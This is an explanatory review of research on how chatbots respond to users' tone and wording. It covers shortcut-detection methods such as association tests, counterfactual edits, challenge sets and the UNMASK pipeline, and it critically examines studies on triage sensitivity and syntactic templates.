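Companies often train and test chatbots on old chats between customers and human agents. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) asked whether people write to chatbots the same way. They had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 score real messages from 1 to 5 on six scales. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher on politeness, 5.3% higher on grammar and 1.4% higher on variety of vocabulary. Differences in informativeness, clarity and emotional intensity were below 1% and not statistically significant. People seem to give chatbots the same information, but less politely and with less careful grammar. Zhang and Yu also describe the messages to chatbots as shorter, but none of the six scales measures length.

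They then tested whether the difference matters for intent detection, which means identifying what a user wants by choosing from a fixed list of options. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on 13,000 opening messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. They also made versions of the training set in which Claude rewrote the messages in a terse or an elaborate style. In the terse style, a courteous request for help with a trip became "paris next month. flights hotels?" Zhang and Yu also tried rewriting the less polished test messages to resemble messages to human agents, without changing the training data.

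| Training messages | Test messages | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Baseline |
| Terse rewrites only | Original | −2.6% |
| Elaborate rewrites only | Original | −1.8% |
| Original, terse and elaborate together | Original | +2.9% |
| Original | Rewritten | −1.9% |

Zhang and Yu conclude that training on varied styles helps a model. This is plausible, but their mixed training set was also larger than the others, and they did not compare it with a single-style set of the same size. The gain was also small. They don't report the baseline accuracy, but a relative improvement of 2.9% is at most 38 more correct answers out of 1,357.

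The terse rewrites used for training exaggerated the style of real messages to chatbots. They lowered the scores for politeness by 18.7%, grammar by 15.8% and vocabulary by 12.8%, while real messages to chatbots scored only about 13%, 5% and 1% below messages to people. The poor result for terse training therefore doesn't show what would happen if the training messages matched the style of real use.

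The study also doesn't show that the model had learned a shortcut, because it did not test whether style predicted particular intents in training or led the model to the wrong ones. Experiments that change only the tone of a message or the arrangement of turns come closer to testing this. Zhang and Yu report accuracy only on messages to chatbots, so they don't establish that the model did worse on those than on messages to people. If unfamiliar style had caused most of the errors, restoring the familiar style should have helped, unless the rewriting removed useful information, as Zhang and Yu suspect. The same language model scored and rewrote the messages, so its treatment of politeness affects both the scores and the rewrites. Other researchers can't check the results because the data are private.

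Developers who test a chatbot with simulated users may miss this change in style. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39.2% of simulated users' turns contained expressions such as "please" or "thank you", compared with 19.9% of real users' turns. A chatbot that relied on politeness could therefore do well with simulated users and fail with real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated users the same tasks that real people had brought to chatbots. The real people wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-4o-mini, playing "a human user", wrote 418 and made grammatical errors at less than a quarter of their rate. A simulator trained on real messages came closer to the real users, writing 90 words and making errors slightly more often than they did.

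### Replies that adapt to the other speaker

People tend to pick up the vocabulary and style of whoever they are talking to, which linguists call **convergence**. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured it in WildChat, a large collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. For a feature *t*, such as containing a negative word, the convergence of speaker B toward speaker A is

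P(B's reply has *t* | A's message has *t*) − P(B's reply has *t*).

If a chatbot uses a negative word in 60% of all its replies but in 80% of its replies to messages that contain a negative word, the score is 0.20.

In English, ChatGPT converged on its users' wording more than they converged on its wording. ChatGPT's average convergence score was 0.068 for function words, such as pronouns and prepositions, compared with 0.035 for its users. For common nouns, ChatGPT scored 0.442 and its users scored 0.141. ChatGPT also converged more than its users in the other seven languages tested. Users converged on ChatGPT about as much as people converged on each other in two other collections of conversations, where the scores for nouns were between 0.10 and 0.13. Some of the gap between ChatGPT and its users for nouns may be due to the length of ChatGPT's replies, which have more room to repeat a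 user's words. The conversations involved only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

In an earlier experiment, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 versions of Gemma and Llama take over one speaker's part in existing dialogues. The models converged strongly, often matching the preceding message more closely than the original speaker had. Models trained to follow instructions generally did this less than models with only pretraining. The researchers suggest that pretraining encourages convergence because it uses whole documents in a consistent style, often by a single author, but they did not test this explanation.

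Convergence makes later turns differ from earlier ones. A user's opening message reflects only the user's own style, but every later message follows a reply that may already have echoed that style. In the training data of a classifier trained on opening messages, like the one in Zhang and Yu's experiment, a word that indicates what the user wants would count once per conversation. If the classifier were then applied to whole conversations, the same word might appear in several turns by both speakers, although the user had given no new evidence. Users may also pick up words from the chatbot, which makes the words in their later messages less reliable clues to what they want.

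In Blevins's data, the rate of convergence did not consistently rise or fall over a conversation. However, as Blevins points out, steady convergence can still make two speakers more alike over time. Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, found the opposite trend in WildChat with a different measure. They compared adjacent turns for shared vocabulary, function words, markers of politeness and emotional tone, then averaged the results. Similarity fell early and then leveled off in conversations between people, but it kept falling in conversations with ChatGPT. The two findings are compatible, because a reply can pick up a user's words and still be unlike the user's message overall. A weakness of both studies is that WildChat's users knew others would see their conversations.

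Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, avoided this by asking 300 people to donate their existing ChatGPT histories. Over about three years, the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. The structure of conversations can therefore keep changing long after a chatbot's launch, and a classifier trained on early conversations might misclassify a user's "yes, do that" as the user's own idea.

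A user's manner can also affect the length of the replies. In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026), models wrote their longest replies to users who sought engagement and their shortest to users who wrote as efficiently as possible. Deleting "please" and "thank you" from the user's turns would therefore leave some traces of the user's style in the transcript, which a classifier could detect from the length of the replies.

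## How can shortcut use be detected from data and behaviour?

If a company suspects that its urgency model relies on "please", it could be suspecting any of three things:

- **Association:** "please" predicts "not urgent" in the training messages.
- **Dependence:** the model's output changes when "please" is added or removed and the rest of the message stays the same.
- **Failure under shift:** because of this dependence, the model makes more errors when customers' manners change.

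A cue can predict the label without the model using it, and a model can depend on a cue without making more errors, as long as the cue keeps matching the label.

Some film reviews on the website IMDB contain a rating such as "8/10". Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, trained BERT to classify reviews as positive or negative, then changed the ratings in 100 test reviews. Deleting the rating flipped 9% of the predictions. Subtracting each rating from ten flipped 34%, and giving positive reviews a 1 and negative reviews a 10 flipped 38%. The model therefore depended on the ratings, but these results don't establish that this would cause errors in use, since few people praise a film and then give it 1/10.

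### Association tests

An association test needs only the labeled data. In the "please" example, 450 of the 500 polite messages are not urgent, so the odds of "not urgent" are 9 to 1. Among the 500 curt messages, the odds are 1 to 9. The ratio of these odds, called the **odds ratio**, is 81, where 1 would mean no association. **Fisher's exact test** gives the probability of an association at least this strong if the cue and the label were unrelated.

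Testing many cues produces false alarms. With a 5% threshold, about 50 of 1,000 unrelated cues would pass by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits these false alarms. It sorts the *m* p-values, one per cue, from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most (*k*/*m*) × 5%, and keeps the first *k* cues. On average, no more than about 5% of the cues it keeps should be false alarms.

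These tests can only find patterns that someone has thought to count. Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that statistics on single words miss abstract patterns, such as how many words two sentences share.

### Partial-input baselines

A partial-input baseline can find cues that nobody has identified. The researcher trains a new model on a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to predict the label, as Gururangan and colleagues did with hypotheses. In an interview, that part might be the interviewer's turns. If the model does better than guessing, that part contains information about the label.

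A model trained on the full input may not use the same information as a model trained on only part of it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with RoBERTa on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A version given only the hypotheses scored 70%, and one given both sentences scored 91%. They then took 300 pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had classified correctly, and rewrote each premise so that the right label changed. For example, changing the setting in one premise from a green field to the Sahara made the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" true instead of false.

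A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept its old answers and got nearly all of these wrong. The full model was right on 76% to 90% of them for five of the six kinds of label change, and on 42% for the sixth, where an open case became an implication. So it was using the premise, though perhaps not as much as it should have. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" and note that a low score doesn't rule out other shortcuts. For instance, a hypothesis-only model can't detect word overlap because it isn't given the premise.

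Running the full model on half the input is also unreliable, because the model has never seen an input without a premise and its answer may reflect only the strangeness of the text. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, instead replace the premise with one from another example chosen at random. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so a model that had answered "implied" or "contradicted" should change its answer. Across ten datasets, they found that how much models relied on one part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3 relied more on one part when its prompt contained more worked examples, even though its accuracy improved.

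A model can pass this test and still use a shortcut. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so a model that only measured word overlap would also stop answering "implied" and pass.

### Counterfactual edits and their controls

Counterfactual edits test whether a model depends on a specific cue. The tester changes the cue, alters as little of the rest of the text as possible, and counts how many predictions flip. Sakib and colleagues did this when they deleted mentions of alcohol from patients' notes. But an edit rarely changes only the cue. Making a message less polite also changes its length and wording, and a model may change its answer after any rewording.

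In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) used 919 medical exam questions to compare the effect of swapping the patient's gender with the effect of paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone. The gender swap changed DeepSeek-R1's answers in 14.9% of cases, and the paraphrase changed them in 14.1%. The 14.9% figure on its own is therefore weak evidence of gender bias.

Suppose a tester makes 200 messages curter and the model's predictions change for 30 of them, or 15%. A neutral paraphrase of the same messages changes 18 predictions, or 9%. Only the difference of 12 messages, or 6 percentage points, is evidence that tone matters more than wording in general.

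Whether the excess could be luck depends on how many messages flip under both edits. If 10 do, then 20 flip only under the tone edit and 8 only under the paraphrase. If the two edits were equally disruptive, a split at least this uneven in that direction would happen about 2% of the time. If no message flips under both, the split is 30 to 18, and the chance is about 6%. The tester therefore needs to make both edits to the same messages and record each message's two results together.

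The direction of the flips is also evidence. If the model treats politeness as a sign that a message can wait, curter versions should mostly flip from "not urgent" to "urgent". General sensitivity to wording should not favor that direction.

The size of the paraphrase also affects the comparison. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens that a paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%, the share of flipped answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. They therefore match each paraphrase in size to the edit it is compared with. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) uses smaller controls, such as changing "said" to "stated" or "Monday" to "Tuesday". These are easy to check for harmlessness, but they would be too small to compare with a complete change of tone.

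A test for shortcut use should compare the effect of an edit with that of a paraphrase, because comparing it with repeated answers to the same question is not enough. Yang and colleagues reanalyzed MedPerturb, a set of patient descriptions edited for gender and style, with two Llama models. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the output more than repeated sampling did. Twelve of those 14 effects were no longer significant when the edit was compared with a paraphrase instead. Across five measures of change, only 5 of 120 tests against the paraphrase were significant.

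That result could also mean that the test is too weak to find anything, so Yang and colleagues added two checks. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases. Making the patient a year older had almost no effect on answers to the same question. The method can therefore detect a large effect and rarely finds one where none should exist. It may still miss small effects, because the analysis used only 100 patient descriptions. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, which would make the comparison too strict.

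Counting how often answers flip can miss a small but real dependence. In another of their experiments, Qwen3-32B read biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a clear and consistent effect. But most scores were so far from the point where the answer changes that gender swaps flipped answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

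### Edits that change the meaning by accident

If an edit changes a model's prediction, that is an error only if the correct answer stayed the same. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tested DistilBERT, a small model, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. When they deleted the word that most influenced each prediction, 17.57% of the predictions changed. They then discarded edited reviews that were much less fluent or no longer had the same meaning, according to two other models. Only 1.71% of the edits both changed the prediction and passed these filters. This makes sense, because the most influential word is often the one that expresses the sentiment, so deleting it can change the correct answer.

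People checked a sample of the edits from this and two other tasks. They judged that 94.7% of the edits the meaning filter accepted had kept the right label, but so had 66 of the 108 it rejected, so the filter discards many valid tests. It can also accept edits that change the label. In one of Chen and Besenk's examples, "It provides a fresh perspective" became "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and the scores they give for this edit pass both filters.

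Even at about 95% accuracy, errors in the edits can account for much of a small effect. Suppose 5% of the 200 tone edits accidentally changed how urgent the message was, and the model's answers changed to match. Ten of the 30 flips would then be correct answers. If the paraphrases had no such errors, those ten would make up most of the 12-message excess. People should therefore read the flipped messages from both sets, ideally without knowing which set each message came from or how the model answered.

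### Challenge sets and worst-group accuracy

Failure under shift is easiest to see on examples where the cue points to the wrong answer. A **challenge set** is a collection of such examples, like HANS for word overlap. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) built one for formality. They took comments labeled neutral, amusement, joy or excitement and had a language model rewrite each in a formal or casual style. In training, neutral comments were always casual, excited comments were always formal, and the other two groups were a mix of both. The challenge set reversed this pattern.

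BERT's accuracy was 89.1% on new comments with the original pattern and 30.2% on the challenge set. Macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each emotion equal weight, fell from 0.805 to 0.313 for BERT and from 0.735 to 0.421 for Llama3-8B, a larger model.

Unfamiliar text can lower scores on a challenge set, as it may have on HANS, but both models here had seen many formal and casual comments in training. However, the researchers added the cue themselves and made it very strong, so the results show that models can learn a shortcut from formality, but not that they often do so from ordinary data. The rewriting may also have made some labels wrong, since a casual version of a neutral comment might sound amused.

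Measuring worst-group accuracy doesn't require new text, because the tester can group existing examples by cue and label. If the tester expects the groups' shares to change, they can estimate overall accuracy after the shift by weighting each group's accuracy by its expected share. This assumes that the messages within each group stay similar.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT to detect toxic comments in CivilComments. Its accuracy was 92.6% overall but 59.0% on toxic comments that mentioned Christians, the worst of 16 groups made by splitting comments about eight identities into toxic and non-toxic. The model's errors in this group were toxic comments it labelled non-toxic. A shortcut that treats religious words as toxic would cause the opposite error. The low score could instead come from a general tendency to answer "not toxic", the more common label. Worst-group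 accuracy can therefore identify the group on which a model does worst without revealing the cause.

The worst group is often small. When Ravuru and Srivastava divided MNLI by label and negation, the worst group had only 87 examples. BERT scored about 62% on it, with a margin of error of roughly ten points either way because there were so few examples.

### UNMASK, step by step

UNMASK combines several of these methods in a pipeline that proposes cues and tests them without human labeling. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to BERT and RoBERTa after training both on MNLI:

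1. **Propose cues.** GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a rule that a computer can run, such as whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the rules. After the removal of faulty rules and near-duplicates, 172 of the 625 suggestions remained.
2. **Test the associations.** The pipeline runs Fisher's exact test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on 70% of the examples, then repeats the test on the other 30%. A cue needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. The ten best cues go forward, with a score that combines the strength of the association, how common the cue is and how reliably it predicts the label.
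3. **Screen the model.** For each cue, the pipeline looks at examples that contain the cue but have a different label from the one it predicts. The model should choose the predicted label more often on these than when the cue is absent.
4. **Remove the cue.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue without changing the right label. The rule confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new version without knowing what the label should be.
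5. **Measure the shift.** The pipeline calculates Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text), where p is the model's probability for the label the cue predicts. A cue counts as verified if this probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

Negation words in the hypothesis had an odds ratio of 2.86 for "contradiction". (Ravuru and Srivastava give this figure for "never" alone in their introduction, but for the whole list of 21 words in their results.) Removing these words lowered the probability of "contradiction" by an average of 7.9 points. The pipeline verified nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Both models had trained on the same data, which contained the same associations, so they differed only in their dependence on those associations.

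According to UNMASK, BERT and RoBERTa both depended on word overlap. But on the HANS pairs where overlap alone leads to the wrong answer, BERT scored 9.5% and RoBERTa 80.5%. Verifying that a model depends on a cue is therefore a poor guide to how often it will fail when the cue is misleading.

The cue with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, was the only one that the pipeline verified for neither model. It pairs a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as evidence that a strong association doesn't guarantee that a model depends on the cue. That is true in general, but this is a weak example. The test used only 27 edited pairs, and the average fall of 7.4 points was close to the 7.9 for negation words, which passed with 421 pairs.

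The edits leave some doubt about how much each cue contributes. In one example, GPT-4o rewrote a claim about temples in Nepal from "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may" to "temples cannot". The pipeline recorded the negation as removed because its list of negation words doesn't include "cannot". The same rewrite removed four cues at once, so the measured shift can't be attributed to any one of them. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that Δp is therefore an upper limit on each cue's contribution.

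A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from CivilComments, and found that 94 had kept the right label, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. The other five MNLI edits were borderline cases that weakened the relationship between the sentences, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". If a tenth of the edits to contradictory pairs really removed the contradiction, even a perfect model's average probability of "contradiction" would fall by up to ten percentage points. Accidental changes in meaning could therefore explain some of the measured shifts, but are unlikely to explain all of them, because the same edits barely affected RoBERTa on three of the cues that BERT used. Comparing each edit with a neutral paraphrase of the same size, as Yang and colleagues recommend, would help to show how much of the shift comes from these accidental changes.

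For sentiment, UNMASK found strong associations, but none of the cues it could test showed dependence. These were five cues on one set of film reviews and eight of the ten on IMDB, all lists of words such as "superb" or "terrible". Ravuru and Srivastava expected no dependence, because such words express the sentiment the model is supposed to detect. But an edit that removes "superb" and keeps the review positive has to leave or add other signs of approval. The result therefore shows only that BERT didn't need those particular words, and it may still have used others of that kind. The ten IMDB cues also didn't include numerical ratings, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues had shown to affect a BERT model trained on the same collection.

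A model can depend on a cue that isn't spurious. On CivilComments, the pipeline verified all ten cues for both models, and the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. An insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so a good model should react to it.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two steps on RewardBench2, a benchmark of chatbot replies in which each prompt comes with a preferred reply and rejected ones. In the safety section, a refusal phrase in answer to a prompt about personal information had an odds ratio of 161 for the preferred reply. In the section on staying on topic, replies of more than 300 words had an odds ratio of 6.39 for rejection. In math, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" predicted preferred answers. The researchers say this recovers known biases of reward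 models, but they didn't test any model on these cues. The results are evidence only of association, and some of the associations may be appropriate, since refusing to reveal personal information is often the right response.

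## Do answers change when only tone or sentence structure changes?

Medical triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, is useful for testing sensitivity to tone because physicians can judge the same edited messages as the models. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test of 6,232 scenarios, which are versions of 1,954 medical cases. Five language models answered yes or no to whether the patient in each scenario could manage at home, whether they should see a clinician in person, and whether they needed something like a lab test or a referral. Ten physicians annotated a subset of the scenarios, with about three physicians reading each, for a total of 7,356 annotations. The physicians' majority answer to each question on the unedited case counted as correct for every version of that case.

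GPT-4o wrote the edited versions. One edit swapped the patient's gender and another removed it. Two others changed the tone, one by making the message more colorful with words such as "really" and "very", and the other by making it more uncertain with words such as "maybe" and "I think". One colorful message began "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze?" The tone edits covered only the two collections of patients' messages, which are posts from a medical forum on Reddit and questions from cancer patients. The other two collections consist of formal case descriptions.

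GPT-4o scored 91.7% on unedited cases, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%. Its accuracy fell by 10.11 percentage points when the patient wrote more colorfully. Formal cases count toward the 91.7% but have no colorful versions, so comparing versions within a collection is safer. In both the Reddit posts and the cancer questions, the colorful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about ten points and the physicians' by about five. On the Reddit posts, GPT-4o fell from 89.9% to 79.8% and the physicians from 88.1% to 83.1%. On the cancer questions, GPT-4o fell from 90.8% to 80.5% and the physicians from 89.9% to 85.0%.

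Some of the physicians' loss of accuracy on the edited cases may have nothing to do with tone. The physicians who read an unedited case also set its correct answers, while different physicians read the edited version and could have disagreed with those answers whatever the tone.

It is also unclear how much of GPT-4o's loss is due to tone. Removing the patient's gender from the cancer questions lowered its accuracy to 78.2%, slightly below its accuracy with the colorful tone, although there were only 58 of these cases. On the Reddit posts, removing gender lowered it to 82.8%. The study also had no neutral paraphrase for comparison.

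### Cases where the physicians' majority did not change

An edit might accidentally make a case more or less urgent. To reduce this problem, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after the edit. The table shows the average change in accuracy on these cases across the three questions, in percentage points.

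| | Gender swapped | Gender removed | More colorful | More uncertain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | −1.4 | −2.1 | −5.4 | −5.4 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.6 | −1.5 | −3.9 | −5.9 | −3.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.8 | −5.4 | −0.3 | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −9.5 | −11.4 | −14.8 | −16.2 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −13.9 | −15.8 | −13.7 | −13.4 | −14.2 |

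The physicians' change (+0.8) is small because the researchers kept only cases where the majority's answer stayed the same, so it isn't evidence that physicians ignore tone. The majority's accuracy can't change in those cases, so only physicians who disagreed with the majority can move the average. Keeping only the cases where GPT-4o's answers stayed the same would have made its change exactly zero.

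Without this filter, the physicians' answers look less consistent. The majority answer about managing at home changed in 59 of 223 cases (26%) when the tone became more colorful. It also changed in 23% of cases when the gender changed, so much of this variation is probably ordinary disagreement between different groups of physicians.

The models' results are more informative, because the filter removes some of the edits that changed the right answer. GPT-4o's loss under the colorful tone is about half as large on the remaining cases as on all cases.

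DeepSeek-R1-32B lost between 13 and 16 points under every edit. A model that reacted specifically to tone should have lost more when a patient added "really" than when "he" became "they". DeepSeek may be sensitive to any rewording, or something else may have differed between its runs on original and edited cases. (The paper's summary gives its average loss on the question about visits as 12.5 points. The detailed results give 22.5, which also fits the overall figure of 14.2.)

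Two versions of a message can differ medically even when the physicians' majority answer stays the same, as Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge. A physician can find one version more worrying and still give the same yes-or-no answer to both. In one cancer case, a patient reported a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing. The uncertain version changed this to "some difficulty", and four of the five models stopped recommending a visit or a test, while the physicians recommended both for either version. The models were probably wrong to change their answers, but "some difficulty" describes a milder symptom.

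An uncertain tone could also have the opposite effect. All five models recommended a test for the uncertain version of a message about stomach pain, but not for the original. A single rule such as "uncertain patients can wait" would not produce both results. Over the whole test, the models were often more likely to recommend unnecessary care after the edits.

A model should sometimes take tone into account. *BayesBench* (2026) simulated anxious patients who exaggerated their symptoms and dismissive ones who played them down. To judge the urgency correctly, a model had to recognize the patient's style and correct for it. The models could recognize the style but did not reliably adjust their answers. For a real patient, a word like "really" might reflect severe pain, anxiety or a habit of speech, and the message alone may not reveal which.

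The triage experiment shows that these models are sensitive to wording, but it doesn't establish that they use a shortcut, because the researchers did not examine whether a colorful or uncertain tone predicted particular answers in the models' training data.

### Earlier and newer tests of tone

Some of the same researchers had already compared people and models in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which uses a smaller set of 800 texts. They compared the judgments of 36 medical students with those of GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med. They concluded that changes in gender and style affected the models more than the students.

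They based this on **mutual information**, which measures how much knowing someone's answer to the original text helps to predict their answer to the edited one. They treated a higher value as a sign of more stable decisions. But the measure also depends on how varied the answers are, as two invented cases show:

- **A steady model.** It recommends a test for 98 of 100 patients and gives every patient the same answer after the edit. The mutual information is only 0.14 bits, because almost every answer is "yes" and there is little to predict.
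- **A less steady student.** The student recommends a test for 50 of 100 patients, then changes five answers in each direction after the edit. The mutual information is 0.53 bits.

The student has the higher score despite changing ten answers when the model changed none. Similarly, the models in MedPerturb could have scored low partly because their answers varied little. They almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended resources such as tests. The reanalysis in *Compared to What?* also weakens the conclusion. It found that most effects of the edits on two Llama models were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

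When the format of the cases changed, the students changed their recommendations about managing at home and using resources more often than the models did. GPT-4 had turned the formal case descriptions into conversations between a doctor and a patient, and then into summaries of those conversations. Some of the changed recommendations may have been reasonable, since a conversation or summary can leave out medical details.

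A newer study tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, in 2026. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the researchers presented 60 cases under 16 conditions each, varying factors such as race, gender and whether someone minimized the symptoms. heise online's *ChatGPT Health* reports that race and gender had no statistically significant effect. But when a borderline case mentioned that friends were not worried, the odds of a less urgent recommendation were 11.7 times as high. That remark adds another person's opinion to the case, so the effect isn't due to tone alone.

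In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in 2026. The original prompts described each case with clinical precision and required the model to choose one of four levels of urgency. The researchers had a language model rewrite the cases as a patient might describe them and told it not to add or remove facts. They also varied whether the models had to choose a level or could answer in their own words.

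| Wording of the case | Accuracy, choosing a level | Accuracy, answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording | 84.4% | 78.7% |

The patient's wording raised accuracy by 2.6 points when the models had to choose a level of urgency and lowered it by about two points when they answered freely. These changes are much smaller than GPT-4o's ten-point loss, even though the rewrites changed the text far more than adding "really" or "maybe" would. However, the prompts that required a choice also differed in some other instructions. Free answers added another source of error, because two language models had to convert them into levels of urgency.

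The two studies also differ in their models, cases and scoring. Fraile Navarro and colleagues accepted either of two neighboring levels for 24 of the 60 cases, so a small change in a recommendation might not have counted as an error. Their results are still a reason not to assume that the losses seen in older models apply to newer ones.

A physician who hadn't seen the models' answers checked all 60 rewrites and found that eight had changed the urgency or the content. Four of the eight had softened signs of urgency. The researchers replaced all eight before the main experiment. The triage edits in *Sense and Sensitivity* were lighter, but a language model wrote those too, so some may also have changed the urgency or the content.

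Tone matters much less when it is separate from the evidence. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) put one of seven introductions, ranging from flattery to threats, before each of 570 multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. GPT-4o's accuracy varied by only 1.2 points across the seven tones and GPT-5-nano's by 0.8. The accuracy of two Gemini 2.5 models varied by 2.5 and 3.0 points.

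Answer length varied more, by up to 44.3% in one model. But the rude introduction also told the model not to "give any extra text", so the difference isn't due to tone alone.

GPT-4o was therefore far more sensitive to tone in triage than in academic questions. It may have learned to associate tone with urgency, while a rude introduction has no obvious connection to the answer to an anatomy question. The difference may instead be due to the triage edits changing the description of the symptoms, while Kumar and Dobariya left the questions themselves unchanged. The two experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

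### Learning a subject from sentence structure

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained models on data in which they had planted a correlation between sentence structure and topic. They define a **syntactic template** as a sequence of parts of speech that occurs frequently in a body of text. For example, "Where is Paris located?" follows the sequence adverb, verb, proper noun, participle. If geography questions often have this structure, a model might learn to treat any sentence that has it as a geography question.

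The researchers took facts from Wikipedia that link two things, such as a place and its country or a person and their occupation. They wrote a vaguely worded template for each kind of fact, so that no word would reveal which kind it was. For example, the template for countries said that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" a country. They then fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 examples and tested whether the models could complete such sentences.

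There were five kinds of test prompt. For the question about Paris, they would look like this:

- **Exact:** the wording used in training, such as "Where is Paris located?"
- **Synonym:** the same template with words of similar meaning, such as "Whereabouts is Paris situated?"
- **Antonym:** the same template with words meant to reverse or break the meaning, such as "Where is Paris undefined?"
- **Disfluent:** the same template filled with random words, such as "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"
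- **Paraphrase:** a similar meaning with a different template, such as "Can you tell me where to find Paris?"

Each kind of prompt came in two versions. One used the wording that belonged to the right kind of fact, and the other used wording that belonged to a different kind, such as a sentence for musical genres applied to a place and its country. These are the results for the largest model, OLMo-2-13B Instruct, as the share of prompts it completed with the expected answer:

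| Kind of prompt | Matching kind of fact | Different kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The researchers had paired each wording with one kind of fact, and when they broke the pairing, the model's score fell from 0.94 to 0.40. This is good evidence that the model had learned the correlation. The smaller models' scores fell similarly, from 0.93 to 0.42 and from 0.92 to 0.51.

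This correlation is less clearly a shortcut. The sentences said only that two things were associated, so only their form indicated which association the researchers wanted. A model that ignored the form would have had to guess whether to complete a sentence about a person with a birthplace, a language or an occupation. In one test, the researchers combined Catalonia with the wording they had used for facts about what kind of thing something is. The model answered "province" instead of the expected "Spain". Given its training, "province" was a sensible answer. The experiment shows that the model used the wording to identify the task, but not that it ignored a clearer indication in the meaning.

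### Grammar, familiar words or memorized facts?

Shaib and colleagues give the example of a model that answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" They suggest that the model recognized the template of a geography question, meaning its sequence of parts of speech. However, their own training experiment gives little support to this explanation. OLMo-2-13B Instruct completed only 13% of disfluent prompts correctly when the template matched the kind of fact, and 24% when it didn't. If the template were enough to produce the answer, a matching one should have helped, but it didn't help in any of the six models they trained, with or without earlier instruction tuning.

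Familiar words may explain the results better than the template does. In the prompts about countries, "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" became "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" in the synonym version. Both contain "is", "to have" and "a", in the same order. The disfluent version was "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under", which keeps only "to". A model that had learned to recognize common words in a familiar order would do well on synonyms and badly on nonsense. Shaib and colleagues suggest instead that the models rely on the template less once a sentence stops being fluent. That is possible, but the template alone still would not explain the results.

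They also cite the high scores on antonym prompts as evidence that sentence structure can override meaning. The antonym prompt for countries was "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with". Lacking a detachment means being connected, so completing the sentence with the right country doesn't contradict it. Other antonym prompts did reverse the meaning, for example by saying that one thing "rarely connects to" another. An average over both types doesn't measure how often the model ignored a real reversal.

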